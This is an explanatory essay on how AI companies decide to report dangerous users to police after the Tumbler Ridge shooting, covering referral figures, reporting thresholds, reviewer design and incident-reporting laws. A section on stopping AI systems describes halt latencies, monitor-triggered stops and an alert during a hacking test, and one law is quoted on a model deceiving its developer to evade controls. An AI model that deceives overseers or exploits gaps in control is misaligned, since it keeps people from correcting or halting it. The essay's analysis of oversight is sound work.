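Outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was, because OpenAI has not released the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government asked for them and OpenAI refused. The province's privacy commissioner then ordered the company to produce documents about its practices and the shooter's use of its products. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review that order.

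The parties also dispute who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed in September claim that OpenAI's investigators recommended a report and that its public-relations side overruled them. British Columbia's lawsuit makes a similar claim about company leaders. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that the global affairs chief took part and denying that public relations played any role. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI has asked for dozens of the victims' claims to be dismissed, arguing that they belong in a Canadian court.

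The province claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible but uncertain. Local police already knew the shooter, having visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. A report about days of violent writing might have led them to take the guns away again, or they might have just added it to a file that already contained several warnings.

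### What OpenAI changed

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under its current rules. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company treats a threat as imminent. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

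O'Leary dates some of the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI banned under the old criteria. An operator that lowers its threshold for reporting should review the cases it narrowly decided not to report, starting with the most recent. One person could review 500 such cases in about three months, at an hour each.

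In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert police. The province's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The premier wants one national standard for when AI companies must report a user.

Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with a linked account if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, which no reviewer can tell from a chat. But the alerts would not have covered an 18-year-old, and a parent may be the person in danger.

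### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every six million users.

The number seems to have risen steeply. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. If both figures count the same thing, the rate has grown 27- to 53-fold. The looser criteria probably account for much of the increase. More users, better detection and more violent conversations may each have contributed, but none is likely to explain a change that large.

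Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI's announcement gave no earlier total for comparison. The announcement also left out which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, and how many conversations they came from.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users planning violence | 200 | 2,000 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
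| Referrals about a user planning violence | 150 | 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 5% |
| Recall | 75% | 0.5% |

Company A and Company B could both announce 200 referrals, even if Company A finds most of the dangerous people and is usually right, while Company B misses nearly all of them and sends the police to 190 people who planned nothing. Knowing how many accounts were flagged would help too. If staff reviewed 2,000 flagged accounts to make 200 referrals, the automated system is fairly precise, but if they reviewed two million, they had very little time for each.

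Data on outcomes is the hardest to collect. Police may never tell the company what they found, and it is hard to tell a prevented attack from one that nobody was going to carry out. An arrest does not prove that a referral was right, and a referral may have stopped someone from causing harm even if no charges followed.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida, which may be the case described in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In the Asia Business Daily case, a man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded places she often went. After OpenAI reported him, a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

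The other report was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and it is much less clear what that case proves. Over almost two months, he wrote messages that police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on June 19, three days after the justice ministry passed on the case and a day before they believed he meant to act.

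BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The head of the cybercrime unit said the search corroborated everything OpenAI had provided. The detained man's lawyer says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Because of delays in the investigation, the man was released in August after 54 days in custody, and by mid-September prosecutors had not charged him. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out, so he may have broken no law even if he was dangerous.

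His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. The replies could greatly change how the messages should be read. For example, "I'd do it on Friday" might be part of a plot if ChatGPT had asked "How does your story end?", but a real plan if a user wrote it unprompted.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

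### How sure should a company be before it calls the police?

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, B the harm that a correct report would prevent, and C the harm that a wrong report would cause. Reporting does more good than harm, on average, when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct report prevents 50 times as much harm as a wrong one causes. The company should then report anyone with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though about 49 out of 50 reports right at that threshold would be wrong. But if police prevent only one in ten of the attacks they hear about, a correct report prevents a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 17%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how effective the local police are.

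The case for more reporting is strong when the possible harm is a mass shooting. If companies report only when they are nearly certain of an attack, they will fail to report most people who later attack someone, because few of them announce a date. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that companies should be legally required to report violent threats, because the people who oversee the safety systems currently also profit from the product.

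Wrong reports do harm that the formula can easily understate. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the distress unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families. In some places, a visit from armed officers is dangerous, particularly for someone in a mental-health crisis. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, which removes a chance to calm them or direct them to help. And a law that punishes companies only for missed threats would push them to report almost everything, so the police would have to find the few real cases among thousands of reports about novelists and angry teenagers.

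Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the company could report threats against others to the police, but ChatGPT responded to suicidal intent by offering professional resources, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The distinction makes sense because a suicidal user may accept help, while the target of a threat usually doesn't know about it. But it works badly for someone like the Brazilian farmer, whose messages combined threats with suicidal intent.

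A lower threshold for reporting to the police seems right when a user describes killing particular people or attacking a school, provided that the company sends the whole conversation and later asks what the police found. If it doesn't ask, it cannot learn whether its threshold is too low.

### The people who review flagged conversations

The reviewers who make these decisions can handle only a tiny share of a large chatbot's traffic, as the earlier workload calculation showed. Urgent cases also require a reviewer to be on duty at all hours. That takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time people once holidays and illness are included. Covering ten languages this way would take about 50 people, even if there were hardly any cases. Machine translation reduces that number, but threats often depend on slang or sarcasm, which it can get wrong.

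At OpenAI, trained staff review a flagged conversation and the user's wider behaviour, then dismiss the flag, act on the account or escalate the case. A smaller group investigates the most serious cases using structured criteria. Each extra stage reduces wrong reports but raises the chance of missing a real threat. For example, if each reviewer would report 80% of dangerous users and 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, requiring two reviewers to agree would result in reports on 64% of dangerous users and 1% of harmless ones.

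| Rule | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% |
| Two reviewers must agree | 64% | 1% |
| Three reviewers must agree | 51% | 0.1% |
| Either of two reviewers can report | 96% | 19% |

If three reviewers could each veto a report, the company would miss half of the dangerous users, even though each reviewer is fairly good. Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so the loss is smaller in practice, but it is still a reason to limit how many people can veto a report. Disagreement is normal. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's mental-health answers disagreed, as did the dozen employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. An operator can measure disagreement by sending some cases to two reviewers separately and by recording the reasons whenever a manager overrules a reviewer.

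Appeals reveal some wrongful bans. OpenAI, for example, lets people appeal against enforcement decisions and reviews those appeals. If a company bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 users appeal and 200 win, at least 2% of the bans were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because many people open another account instead of appealing. Appeals also come too late for someone the police have already visited, and they don't uncover dangerous users the company failed to ban.

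Social media companies have dealt with flagged content for longer than AI companies have. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta decided to use automated searches mainly for illegal and severe violations, and to wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones.

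Meta's estimate implies a precision of 80–90%, which many AI filters for rare harms could not reach. The estimate does not measure how much harmful content Meta missed. Meta's solution suits chatbots poorly. Other people can see a Facebook post and report it, but usually nobody else sees a user's conversation with ChatGPT. Meta can also restore a post after removing it.

Reviewing flagged material can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators that the material they reviewed had damaged their mental health. Reviewers of chatbot conversations may see fewer graphic images, but they carry more responsibility for what happens next. Kwon told Bond that OpenAI's staff know one of their decisions could stay with them for life. Shorter shifts and regular breaks from violent material help protect reviewers, but they also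 require hiring more people, each of whom gets less practice.

### Who can stop a system, and how fast?

Sometimes the danger comes from the AI system itself, and banning a user would not help. OpenAI's central control system can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but giving the order can take much longer. The company's targets allow 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for staff to check it. If both steps took the full time, an agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that hour and up to seven more during the halt.

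Allowing a monitor to stop the job itself removes most of the delay. It also causes more false stops, which researchers can tolerate if the software saves their work regularly. Under OpenAI's rule, staff also pause by default when they are unsure, whereas in June they let the hacking test continue after an alert.

Public products are harder to stop because many people depend on them. If the hardware retailer's assistant starts recommending dangerous mixtures of cleaning products, the retailer can switch it off within minutes and send customers to a telephone line. The developer can withdraw the model from every deployer at once, but hospitals and banks where it was working well would also lose it. A cloud provider can stop only the copies on its own computers, and nobody can stop an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

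An operator therefore also needs more limited controls, such as turning off one tool like web browsing, blocking one subject, or returning to the previous version after a faulty update. It also needs to decide in advance who may use each control, because an engineer who has to wake an executive for permission at night will probably wait for more evidence first.

### What the law requires companies to report

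California, New York and the European Union each require developers of the most capable models to tell the authorities about certain incidents.

| Law | Applies | What counts as an incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
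| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's voluntary code of practice replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The AI Act separately sets limits of two to 15 days for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

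The laws' definitions matter more than their deadlines. California's law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's definition has no such minimum and includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so one death can qualify.

None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, even if they had been in force and covered Canada. They concern harm that has already happened or a model that is out of control, whereas OpenAI had a user who might become violent. After the shooting, California's definition would probably still not have applied. The EU's might have, but only if ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths, which nobody can assess without reading the conversations.

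The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up detection. Anthropic's false murder tip took 81 days to reach the Philadelphia police, but it injured nobody and probably would not have counted as an incident under any of the three laws.
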